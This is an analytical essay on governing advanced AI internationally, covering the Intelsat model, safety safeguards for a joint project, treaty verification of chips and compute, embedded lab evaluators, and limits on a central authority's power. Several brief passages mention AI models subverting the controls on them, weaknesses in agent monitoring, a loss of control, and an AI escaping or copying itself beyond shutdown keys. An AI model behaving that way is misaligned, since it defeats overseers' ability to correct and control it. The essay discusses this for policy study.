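Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, gave its largest member, the United States, much more power than the others. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, an American company, to work with other countries on the network. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half its shares and the public owned the rest. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed a temporary agreement. The members provided capital, paid to use the satellites and shared the returns, while COMSAT managed the network and other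 companies competed to build it.

| | CERN | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Contributions based on national income | Investment and charges for use | Investment and charges for use |
| Votes | One per state | Based on expected use: US about 60% at first, at least 50.5% | Based on use: US at most 40%, plus an assembly with one vote per state |
| Management | Its own organisation | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |

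The United States had a guaranteed majority but could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of its own, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then proceed without Europe if all three supported it.

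Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a useful model because satellites had both commercial and strategic value, as AGI would. The United States had the technology to build a satellite network alone, but wanted partners because it hoped to gain influence in developing countries during the Cold War. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from creating a monopoly that served only rich countries. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. It later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

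American allies would have more to bargain with over AGI than they had over satellites, since Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and a Dutch company makes essential equipment for producing them. But AGI would have much greater military importance, so the United States might be less willing to share it. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few close allies. It presents Intelsat as one way to organise a joint AGI project, without claiming that such a project would be desirable.

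The renegotiation is the hardest part of the model to copy. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could wait for better terms, and the United States gave up future influence in exchange for immediate control. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make this trade in AI if its lead is growing. The difficulty would be greatest after an intelligence explosion, when the other members would most need the agreement's protection but the project could be powerful enough for its leading member to ignore the promise to renegotiate.

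### Delay, spies and rivals

Bostrom doubts that a CERN for AGI would work and would prefer companies in which people everywhere can invest. A CERN for AGI would need massive public funding and a new legal structure, which could take a long time to agree on. It might also develop AI more slowly than a company would. Its staff would come from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, which would make espionage very hard to prevent. CERN avoids this problem because it has little reason to keep its research secret.

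Intelsat's history weakens the objection about delay, at least for a small group of allies. Its members signed the temporary agreement two years after Congress passed the law, even though the United States had done little planning beforehand. That is quick for an international organisation, but an AI company can release several generations of models in two years. Forethought found that the United States kept the talks small partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay negotiations at the United Nations. A project that included every major power would probably take longer.

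Bostrom's objection about rivals is stronger. Neither CERN nor Intelsat could prohibit competing projects. The Soviet Union set up a rival satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, and several countries built national or regional systems. Intersputnik remained small and did Intelsat little harm. But a rival AGI project much smaller than the joint one could still be dangerous, because a single uncontrolled system might cause a disaster.

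States would therefore need a separate agreement to ban competing projects, and both the United States and China would have to accept it. Bostrom argues that if they were willing to accept such a ban, they might also agree to let one widely owned company develop AGI. He concedes that they might find it easier to give up their own projects for a joint one than for an American corporation. This is probably the best political argument for a joint project, but it depends on an agreement that neither government has yet offered.

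### Seven safeguards for a single project

A single project would still need to avoid building AI it couldn't control. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven safeguards for a project run by the US government, without judging whether such a project is likely or desirable. She developed them partly from semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper doesn't report how many experts were interviewed or how many supported each safeguard, so the proposals are informed suggestions that can't be taken as an expert consensus.

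| Safeguard | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and when a dangerous ability appears; staff can dissent without punishment |
| Pauses | Staff can stop a training run in an emergency, and teams must show that it is safe to continue |
| Board | Civilian technical experts can refuse permission to train or use a model |
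| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rival countries' progress and plan for crises such as theft of the model or threats of war |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check international limits on AI, including controls built into chips |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits how much authority AI researchers have and how far they speed up the work |

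Several of these come from other dangerous or complex work. Workers on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line when they suspect a fault. Similarly, any member of a technical team could halt a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. This gives a lot of power to an employee who wants to sabotage the project, but without help they could cause only a short delay.

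Hastings-Woodhouse would handle urgent reports by copying the system that US agencies use to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, that system cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. The analysts who track China would work separately from the people building AGI, because developers could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project later believed that mistaken fears about German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious.

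The board would meet at fixed points, such as before training and before staff used a new model internally. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Only a supermajority of the board could approve it. Congress would give the board its authority by law, so a joint project would need a treaty to give its board similar authority over every member.

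Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore have to pause, possibly for a long time. Governments that had created it to reach AGI before China would face strong pressure to relax the rules, even though no Western competitor remained.

Private companies could adopt most of the seven safeguards too, so the safeguards alone are not a reason to merge developers. They also do little to address Davidson and Hadshar's main objection, the concentration of power. Hastings-Woodhouse includes an attempted coup among the crises to plan for, but doesn't otherwise discuss this problem in her paper. A project could follow all seven safeguards, build an AGI that obeyed its instructions perfectly, and still give the people who controlled it too much power for anyone else to challenge.

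## How an international agreement would be checked

A government can inspect its own AI project, but a rival government will want evidence that it can check for itself. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size. If one of them secretly broke the agreement, the other would fall behind while the danger remained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can trust others to do the same. Verification would provide the assurance that a stag hunt requires. In a prisoner's dilemma, where assurance alone is not enough, states would still need verification to detect violations before they could penalise them.

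Inspectors could also steal a model or other secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, says an ideal scheme would show that a state was following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

The United States might not need a verified international agreement for a while. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accept that the United States could control frontier AI development through its own laws alone if export controls and very strong security preserved its lead. China would still have no way to know whether the United States was being careful.

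### What inspectors could look at

Inspectors can count a developer's chips, measure the power its data centres use, compare the records of a training run with what the chips did, and interview its staff. Outsiders can also test a model after its release, though it may already have spread by then.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming what a state has declared and searching for what it hasn't. They describe six layers: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to evade all of them.

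*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. A Lawfare essay that builds on the report concludes that verification is possible but not trivial. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful. These three opinions are not independent, though, because Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, both helped write the Oxford report.

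### Inspecting a data centre step by step

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and a data centre has 10,000 AI chips. The procedure below combines ideas from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart. The numbers are illustrative.

The government first declares where its AI chips are and who owns them, and a registry records every later sale or move. New chips are fairly easy to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Older chips are harder to follow because millions already exist, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

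Inspectors then visit the data centre and look for a random sample of the declared chips. If 500 of the 10,000 were missing, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). Cameras and guarded exits make it hard to move chips between visits.

Inspectors who have counted the chips still need to know what the chips are doing. The operator therefore logs every job, and the inspectors check whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. To rule out such a run, the inspectors must account for more than 90% of the month's chip time. A violator could also combine unexplained time from several sites, so with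 ten data centres of this size, the inspectors would have to account for more than 99% at each.

The operator could falsify the log, so the inspectors rerun parts of randomly chosen jobs from it. They do this in a separate, smaller data centre that both countries have secured, so they can check whether the results match without taking away the code or data. The comparison is difficult because the same model can produce slightly different results each time it runs. Power sensors or network taps can also help check whether the operator left a job out of the log. Power use alone is weak evidence because, according to Scher and Thiergart, a state could probably disguise a training run as other work.

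If the treaty also requires safety tests, the inspectors need to know that the model they test is the one the developer uses. They could run the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and keeps the model hidden. Some chips already on sale have this feature, but it may not withstand an attack by a capable state.

Military data centres are a harder case, because a government may refuse to let foreigners examine any of the code. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves but send very little outside the group. They could still answer users' questions but couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need to watch the building and its equipment but wouldn't need to see the code, so armed forces may find this option the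 easiest to accept.

The inspectors must also look for undeclared sites, using electricity records, satellite images, and help from intelligence agencies and informants. A state could refuse an inspection, but Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation. The veto in MIRI's draft treaty could weaken such a rule for the United States and China.

### How soon the tools could be ready

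| Mechanism | State of development | Lead time or remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips, with cameras | Methods exist in nuclear arms control | Could start immediately if states allow access |
| Registry of chips | Proposed | Less than a year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Exist in other fields | Relatively little preparation |
| National intelligence | Exists | A state can start alone |
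| Limits on connections between chips | Proposed | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure devices added to existing chips | Proposed | One to two years to develop, about another to make and fit |
| Chips that can prove their location to an inspector | Basic features exist, but probably not secure against states | At least two years, then more than a year to replace much of the stock |
| Network taps, or power sensors with re-run jobs | Proposed, with some parts available | Substantial research |

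The figures in years are Scher and Thiergart's rough estimates, published in November 2024, of how long the work would take once somebody committed to it. The devices may therefore not be ready even after two years. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the design of suitable network taps and tamper-proof enclosures among the unsolved problems. They expected states to be able to get around the technical layers until research had made substantial progress.

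A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on visits, cameras, interviews and spies. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Such access would be diplomatically awkward, because the governments that trust each other least would have to give inspectors the most access. If governments wait for a crisis before they fund less intrusive devices, they could spend two or three years without them. Funding the research now is a modest commitment by comparison, and national regulators could use many of the same tools even without a treaty.

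### How a fixed limit wears away

MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a dangerous capability takes exactly that much to train when the treaty begins. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, the same capability needs 10^24/r^t after t years:

| Years after the treaty begins | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
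| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 |

Within a year, the ban no longer covers the capability it was meant to prevent. The approval requirement starts at 10^22 FLOP, so it covers that capability for longer, about 4.2 years at the threefold rate and 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. After that, a developer could train the dangerous model without approval.

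Inspectors would also have to look for far fewer chips. With the chips in the earlier example, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 chips 29 days. After three years of threefold annual improvement, a single eight-chip server could do the equivalent work in about four and a half months. At the sixfold rate, it would take 17 days.

Even the original limit is low for the verification technology researchers have proposed. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times MIRI's limit. A higher limit would be easier to check but would allow more powerful models, so negotiators can't set the limit on safety grounds alone.

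Belfield discusses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that triggers extra scrutiny and is meant to rise over time, so that it affects only a few leading systems. A rising threshold makes sense if the danger comes from the newest models, whose abilities nobody yet knows, but it doesn't keep older capabilities out of reach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also uses a threshold to trigger oversight, with audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management.

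MIRI's draft relies on its technical body to lower its limits as methods improve, and on its research ban to slow that improvement. If methods improve threefold a year, the limit has to fall by two-thirds every year to compensate. Over three years, the two rates in the table produce results that differ by a factor of eight, so the technical body would need to know how fast methods were really improving. Because companies keep many of their best methods secret, the body would need access to their research as well as their chips.

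### Evaluators inside the companies

Similar access now exists on a small scale, and it is voluntary. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

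On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step of his plan, which is to have independent evaluators on the company's premises. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access".

Anthropic was the first company to give outside evaluators this level of access. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove certain narrow kinds of information, and METR may publicly object to the cuts. Other evaluators have less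 freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with a more limited scheme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access.

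Those limits are considerable. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR proposed a broad survey, but its first assessment covers only one training run. thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

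Even limited access can be useful. METR says that one of its employees and one from Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents after testing it for three weeks. It is too early to say what the embedded teams will add. Since October, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it was already reviewing such reports before its team was embedded there.

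All of this depends on the companies' consent. A company chooses its evaluators, negotiates what they may examine and can decline to renew the arrangement. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. An inspector with a legal right of entry could ask for the Slack messages and treat a refusal as a violation. Courts have some of this power too. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A judge in that case could order OpenAI to produce records that its assessors never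 see.

American evaluators chosen by American companies would not satisfy the Chinese government either. But the schemes are useful practice for international inspectors, because they test how outsiders can work near valuable secrets and who decides what they may publish. For example, METR's team at Anthropic does not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. Inspectors from rival states would need much stricter separation.

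### Whether a violator would be caught in time

Sceptics doubt that any of this would stop a determined state. International inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and AI chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation. They also look much like other computers from a distance. Scher and Thiergart think a search might find a secret data centre with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not rely on finding smaller ones. A hidden site with only 5,000 of the chips in the earlier example could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in six days. A state could also spread a run across several small sites.

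They propose tracking chips from the factory onward, so that a state has few to hide. The machines that make advanced chips are also scarce enough to track, and they think this could prevent secret production for years. The approach is good for new chips but weaker for those already sold, so a treaty would have to begin with an incomplete count.

Supporters can also reply that verification only has to make it likely that violations are discovered early enough for other states to respond. Scher and Thiergart would like the checks to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, but think weaker measures are still useful in combination. Suppose a secret project takes 12 months, inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering it each month, and other states need three months to stop it. The chance of discovering it within the first nine months, while there is still time to stop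 it, is about 87%.

The reply depends on the project being slow. If better methods cut it to four months, only a discovery in the first month would be early enough, and the chance of discovering it in time falls to 20%. Several layers of verification would raise these odds, but a project with a small, loyal staff might evade whistleblowers, interviews and spies all together. The argument for verification is therefore strongest while dangerous models require large, long training runs, but an intelligence explosion could end that period quickly.

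Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, are the hardest problem. Scher and Thiergart's best idea for monitoring a model's use is to keep its weights inside a closely watched data centre, which is impossible once the weights are public. Anyone who starts with a capable open model can also skip most of the training that inspectors are looking for. A treaty could forbid new releases, and violations would be easy to spot because inspectors could see the releases too. But inspectors could not retrieve the copies people already had.

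## How to keep a central authority from abusing its power

An authority that could find hidden data centres, enter laboratories and stop forbidden training would be powerful enough to be dangerous itself. The oldest objection to such a body, made long before AI, is that people under a bad world government would have nowhere to go and nobody outside to help them. People under a bad national government can try to leave, and other countries can put pressure on that government or even overthrow it.

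### No rival and no refuge

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that states with no common law threaten each other just by being neighbours, much as people would without a government. He accepted that the rational solution was a single state made up of many nations. But states refuse to give up their independence, so he settled for a league that would protect its members' freedom without ruling them. He called it a "negative surrogate" for a world republic and admitted that war could always break out again.

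Kant also had reason to welcome the refusal. In a supplement to the essay, he argued that separate states, even with the risk of war, are better than one power that has outgrown and absorbed the others. He thought laws lose force as a government's reach grows, so this universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Friedrich Schlegel replied in *Essay on the Concept of Republicanism* (1796) that an international state need not fuse its members into one. He was right that a federation differs from a conquest, but the members of a federation would still need a way to stop its centre from taking over.

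The economist Bryan Caplan gives a modern version of the objection in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, which tried to control almost every part of life, did not last longer. Only defeat in war removed the Nazis. In the Soviet Union and China, communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and it softened only after they died and less ruthless leaders replaced them. Caplan concludes that such regimes are weakest at succession.

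Totalitarian regimes find it harder to control succession when other countries exist. Senior officials see that people abroad are richer and happier, and lose faith in their own system. A regime can cut off contact to keep its future leaders loyal, but it then falls behind and risks conquest. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have nothing to compare it with and no rival could overtake it. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the totalitarian regimes of the last century.

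In 2008 Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He admits that his estimates involve a lot of guesswork, and he treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly a single case. But the gap between them gives a rough sense of how much a single world government would raise the risk. On his numbers, an AI agency that made such a government two percentage points more likely would add about half a percentage point to the risk of lasting totalitarianism (0.02 × 24.9%).

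Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed, but he worries that people will exaggerate other dangers and unite the world to deal with them. He describes how a global environmental agency might grow into a political union because it would need so much influence over its members' economies. An AI agency could grow in the same way, since AI affects almost every industry. If it became totalitarian, it might also become worse at its original job. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

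Even a democratic world government would lack some of the checks on national ones. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, written by a supporter of globalisation, argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by leaving. Voters who already know little about national policy would also find a world government harder to judge.

Owen Cotton-Barratt applies this kind of objection to AI in an essay he calls deliberately one-sided. He compares a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts those who use it. He thinks power corrupts mainly because its holder no longer depends on other people or has to care what they think. He would have misgivings even if the project's leaders behaved well, because everyone else would live at their mercy, like slaves with a kind master. He thinks a large coalition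 of countries would be better than one company or state, but still partly illegitimate unless the countries' citizens had agreed to it, and there might be no time to ask them if AI were advancing quickly.

These warnings apply most strongly to a body that can use force against everyone. An agency that certifies national regulators has no army, and a country that rejects its rules loses trade but keeps its independence. A joint project with a monopoly on AGI is much closer to what Kant and Caplan feared.

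### How AI could make a tyranny last

Kant expected a world monarchy to weaken because its laws would lose force over such a large area. AI could remove that weakness by making expert attention, and therefore surveillance, much cheaper, as the policy analyst Dean Ball explains in an interview with Persuasion.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make a regime last longer, since the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater danger to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top. In 2008 he imagined that rulers might use brain scans or genetic tests to exclude sceptics, or extend their own lives so that they rarely needed successors. With AI, a ruler could more simply give AI systems fixed instructions to keep enforcing his policies after his death.

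If AI made reformers less likely to come to power, a regime would be much more likely to survive unchanged over a long period. Suppose a regime changes leaders every 20 years, so that it has 50 successions in a thousand years. If each succession has a 20% chance of producing a reformer, the regime has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving all 50 unchanged (0.8^50). If AI reduces the chance of a reformer to 1%, the regime's chance of surviving unchanged rises to 61%.

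*Liberty by Design* observes that most human soldiers would never fire on civilians, so replacing them with machines makes a coup easier in any country. But other countries' armies would still limit what the new ruler could do. If a world authority had the only army and its soldiers were machines, neither foreign armies nor its own troops could restrain it.

Technology doesn't always help the ruler. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people in communist countries organise and learn about the outside world, and Caplan concedes that future inventions are hard to predict. But those machines helped dissidents because dissidents could get hold of them. AI would help in the same way only if people outside the central authority had capable systems of their own. This is a reason to be wary of a monopoly on AI, even when it makes accidents less likely.

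### What Bostrom says about his own surveillance proposal

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom imagines stopping lone attackers with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

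Even an accurate system would accuse many innocent people. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might want to cause such destruction and be impossible to deter. One in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. If the software caught them all but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would also accuse 800,000 others, or 100 for each real plotter. Bostrom suggests that after losing a few great cities, the public might well support locking up that many innocent people for each plotter.

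The system he imagines would blur intimate images and monitor its own officers, but he accepts that surveillance could still protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who know they are always being recorded might become timid and conventional. He also warns that a world government could become a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He lists benefits too, including less crime and fewer wars, but does not judge whether they outweigh the dangers.

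Bostrom says his argument supports only a power to prevent acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle disputes between states that could devastate civilisation. But the paper doesn't explain how to keep the power so narrow, and the technology would make that difficult. Software that can recognise bomb-making from hand movements and nearby objects could also recognise a banned political meeting, and its operators could change the target without replacing any cameras. Bostrom adds that, as far as the vulnerable world argument is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose order on the rest. Such an arrangement would come very close to the universal monarchy that Kant warned against.

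### Mutual restraint instead of a world ruler

The best reply to the tyranny objection is that states can restrain each other without creating a ruler above them. The political scientist Daniel Deudney develops this idea, which he calls republican security theory, in his book *Bounding Power*. In a review, Inoguchi (2008) calls the book a "masterly contribution" to the revival of classical political theory in the study of world politics.

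Deudney argues that people are in danger both under anarchy, where nothing stops their neighbours from attacking them, and under hierarchy, where nothing stops their ruler from doing so. A republic tries to avoid both dangers by having its parts check each other. The size of the area that needs such checks depends on the weapons of the time. When armies moved on foot, distant peoples could safely ignore one another, but once missiles could destroy a city on another continent within an hour, worldwide anarchy became too dangerous.

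His main historical example is the United States between its constitution and the Civil War. The states stopped making war on each other and accepted a common government, but they kept their own militias, while the federal army stayed small and Congress, the president and the courts shared federal power. This differs from a world government with a monopoly of force:

| Arrangement | Who holds force | What stops a dangerous state | What stops the centre |
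|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | Each state | Rivals, by threats or war | There is no centre |
| Mutual restraint | Several states, within agreed limits | Inspection, and the others' power to halt its work | Members keep their own forces and can refuse to cooperate |
| World government | The centre alone | The centre's police or army | Its own constitution |

The American example is mixed evidence. The union lasted more than seventy years without being led by a tyrant, but then broke down in civil war, and slavery was legal in many states throughout. Restraints between governments do little for people whose own government oppresses them. Two authoritarian states could honour a perfect AI treaty with each other and still use AI to control their citizens.

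In 2024, Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied republican constitutionalism to the control of superintelligence, which raises both of the dangers Deudney describes, anarchy and hierarchy. The race between states is a danger of anarchy. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped human control might put itself at the top. A treaty based on mutual restraint could let the United States and China inspect and halt each other's largest training runs without giving either country, or a new agency, sole control of the best model.

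However, mutual restraint works only while the parties remain roughly equal in power. A state that had gained a decisive strategic advantage could ignore a treaty that its rivals could no longer enforce, so the restraints would have to be in place before an intelligence explosion began. They would also do little to stop a lone attacker using common materials, and individual states would still have to police that threat.

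### Limits on an authority's powers

*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI dictatorship, recommends studying how writers on constitutional design, from Polybius to James Madison, proposed to keep rulers within their limits. Most of their safeguards could apply to an AI authority, though each has a typical way of failing.

A narrow mandate prevents an authority from using a power granted for one danger to control something else. A treaty could let it rule on training runs above a fixed size but give it no power over what people write or which products they sell. But as methods improve, smaller runs will be able to produce dangerous models, so the authority will have good reasons to ask for a wider mandate. The limit will have little effect if the authority can decide for itself what its mandate covers.

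An expiry date stops an emergency power from becoming permanent just because nobody repeals it. Lucas Assis, an independent researcher, models crisis powers on the Roman Republic, which appointed a dictator in emergencies, normally for no more than six months. This worked for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Both men had armies loyal to them personally, so an expiry date works only if someone is strong enough to enforce it. It also lets any member whose vote is needed for renewal demand something in return.

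The case for having one body make the rules and another inspect compliance follows directly from Kant, who defined despotism as a state carrying out laws that it has itself decreed. If the same officials do both, they can write a rule to catch a particular company and then find it guilty. With separate bodies, the officials who write the rules don't choose which companies to inspect, and the inspectors can't change the rules. The separation becomes a formality if one powerful government fills the senior posts in both bodies, or if both depend on the same company for technical information.

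Courts let a state or company challenge an order and make the authority produce its evidence, but they are weak against large states. After the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua and against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The United States also disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals body by blocking new appointments until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear a case. AI cases would be harder still if the evidence came from intelligence agencies, because the accused might never see it.

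Weighted votes prevent a majority of small members from giving orders to the countries that have most of the chips. Those countries would probably refuse to join otherwise. But weighted votes also give large members a veto. At the International Monetary Fund, for example, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them with its share of about 16.5%. Requiring both a weighted majority and a majority of countries would protect small members from unwelcome decisions but make every decision harder to reach.

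Openness makes abuse harder to hide. An authority could publish its votes, the reasons for its decisions and the number of inspections in each country, so that journalists and legislators could see whether it was treating some members more harshly. It couldn't publish everything, because an inspection report may contain a company's secrets or instructions for an attack. Officials could then withhold embarrassing material by claiming that its release would threaten security. Setting a fixed date for releasing old files would help, although the damage might be permanent by then.

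### Nine keys to a data centre

These safeguards all depend on somebody obeying a vote, a deadline or a judgment. The shared shutdown keys that Bostrom suggests would instead act directly on the hardware. They fit Deudney's theory well, since the keyholders could stop a project but not command it.

Suppose nine parties each hold a digital key to a large data centre, and each day the chips continue training only if at least four holders send a signal. It takes six holders to stop training by staying silent, because if only five did, the other four could keep it running. With n holders and k signals needed, it takes n − k + 1 holders to stop training.

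If the chips need signals to continue, cutting their connection stops them. If they instead ran until six holders sent a command to stop, the voting rule would be the same, but a host government that wanted to keep training could cut the connection before the command arrived. Missed signals are a small problem by comparison. If each holder had an independent 10% chance of failing to send its signal on any day, six or more would fail on the same day only about once in 43 years.

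The number of signals matters much more when holders disagree about danger. Suppose that each holder, judging independently, has an 80% chance of withholding its signal if a training run is really dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe:

| Signals needed to continue | Holders needed to halt | Chance of halting a dangerous run | Chance of halting a safe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13% | Less than 0.001% |
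| 4 | 6 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 98% | 2% |
| 6 | 4 | 99.7% | 9% |
| 9 | 1 | Almost 100% | 87% |

If all nine holders must agree to halt training, most dangerous runs continue, and if any one of them can halt it, most safe runs stop. Requiring four or five signals works well in this example, but only if the holders decide independently. If four of them always followed the host government, the other five would find it harder to stop a run. If six followed a rival government, that government could stop training whenever it liked.

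Choosing the holders is therefore likely to be the hardest part of the negotiation. The United States would not accept six holders who might side with China, and China would not trust a scheme in which the United States and three close allies held keys. Each might accept nine holders if neither could count on four of them for support or on six to oppose the other. Several holders would then have to be independent of both, such as neutral states or scientific bodies, and both governments would have a strong incentive to bribe, threaten or hack them.

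Six holders could also demand money or political concessions in return for their signals. This threat would be less serious if the keys controlled only new training, so that hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models. A treaty could also let a halt lapse after a month unless the holders gave a court evidence of danger, but this would bring back all the weaknesses of courts.

A host government could try to evade the scheme by removing the locks from its chips or secretly making chips without them. The other parties would need inspectors to detect this, so the keys depend on verification. The keys would also be no help against a model that had already copied itself to computers outside the scheme.

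### Capture and paralysis

An AI authority might serve a few powerful members while appearing neutral, or it might be unable to do anything at all. Given how existing international bodies behave, either failure seems more likely in the near future than a world dictatorship.

Large states can capture such a body without breaking its rules, by providing most of its money, lending it experts and supplying the intelligence its inspections depend on. Donors provide most of the World Health Organization's budget voluntarily and often specify how to spend it, which gives them influence over its priorities without extra votes. An AI authority that relied on American intelligence to find secret data centres would probably find more of them in China than in the United States, even if its inspectors were honest.

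Companies have a similar advantage because they employ most of the people who understand frontier models. An inspector who hopes to work for OpenAI or Anthropic has a reason to avoid a fight with them. Leading companies might also support strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Better pay for inspectors and a waiting period before they can join a company would help, but a long wait might discourage good candidates. Fixed contributions from every member would make the authority less dependent on particular donors.

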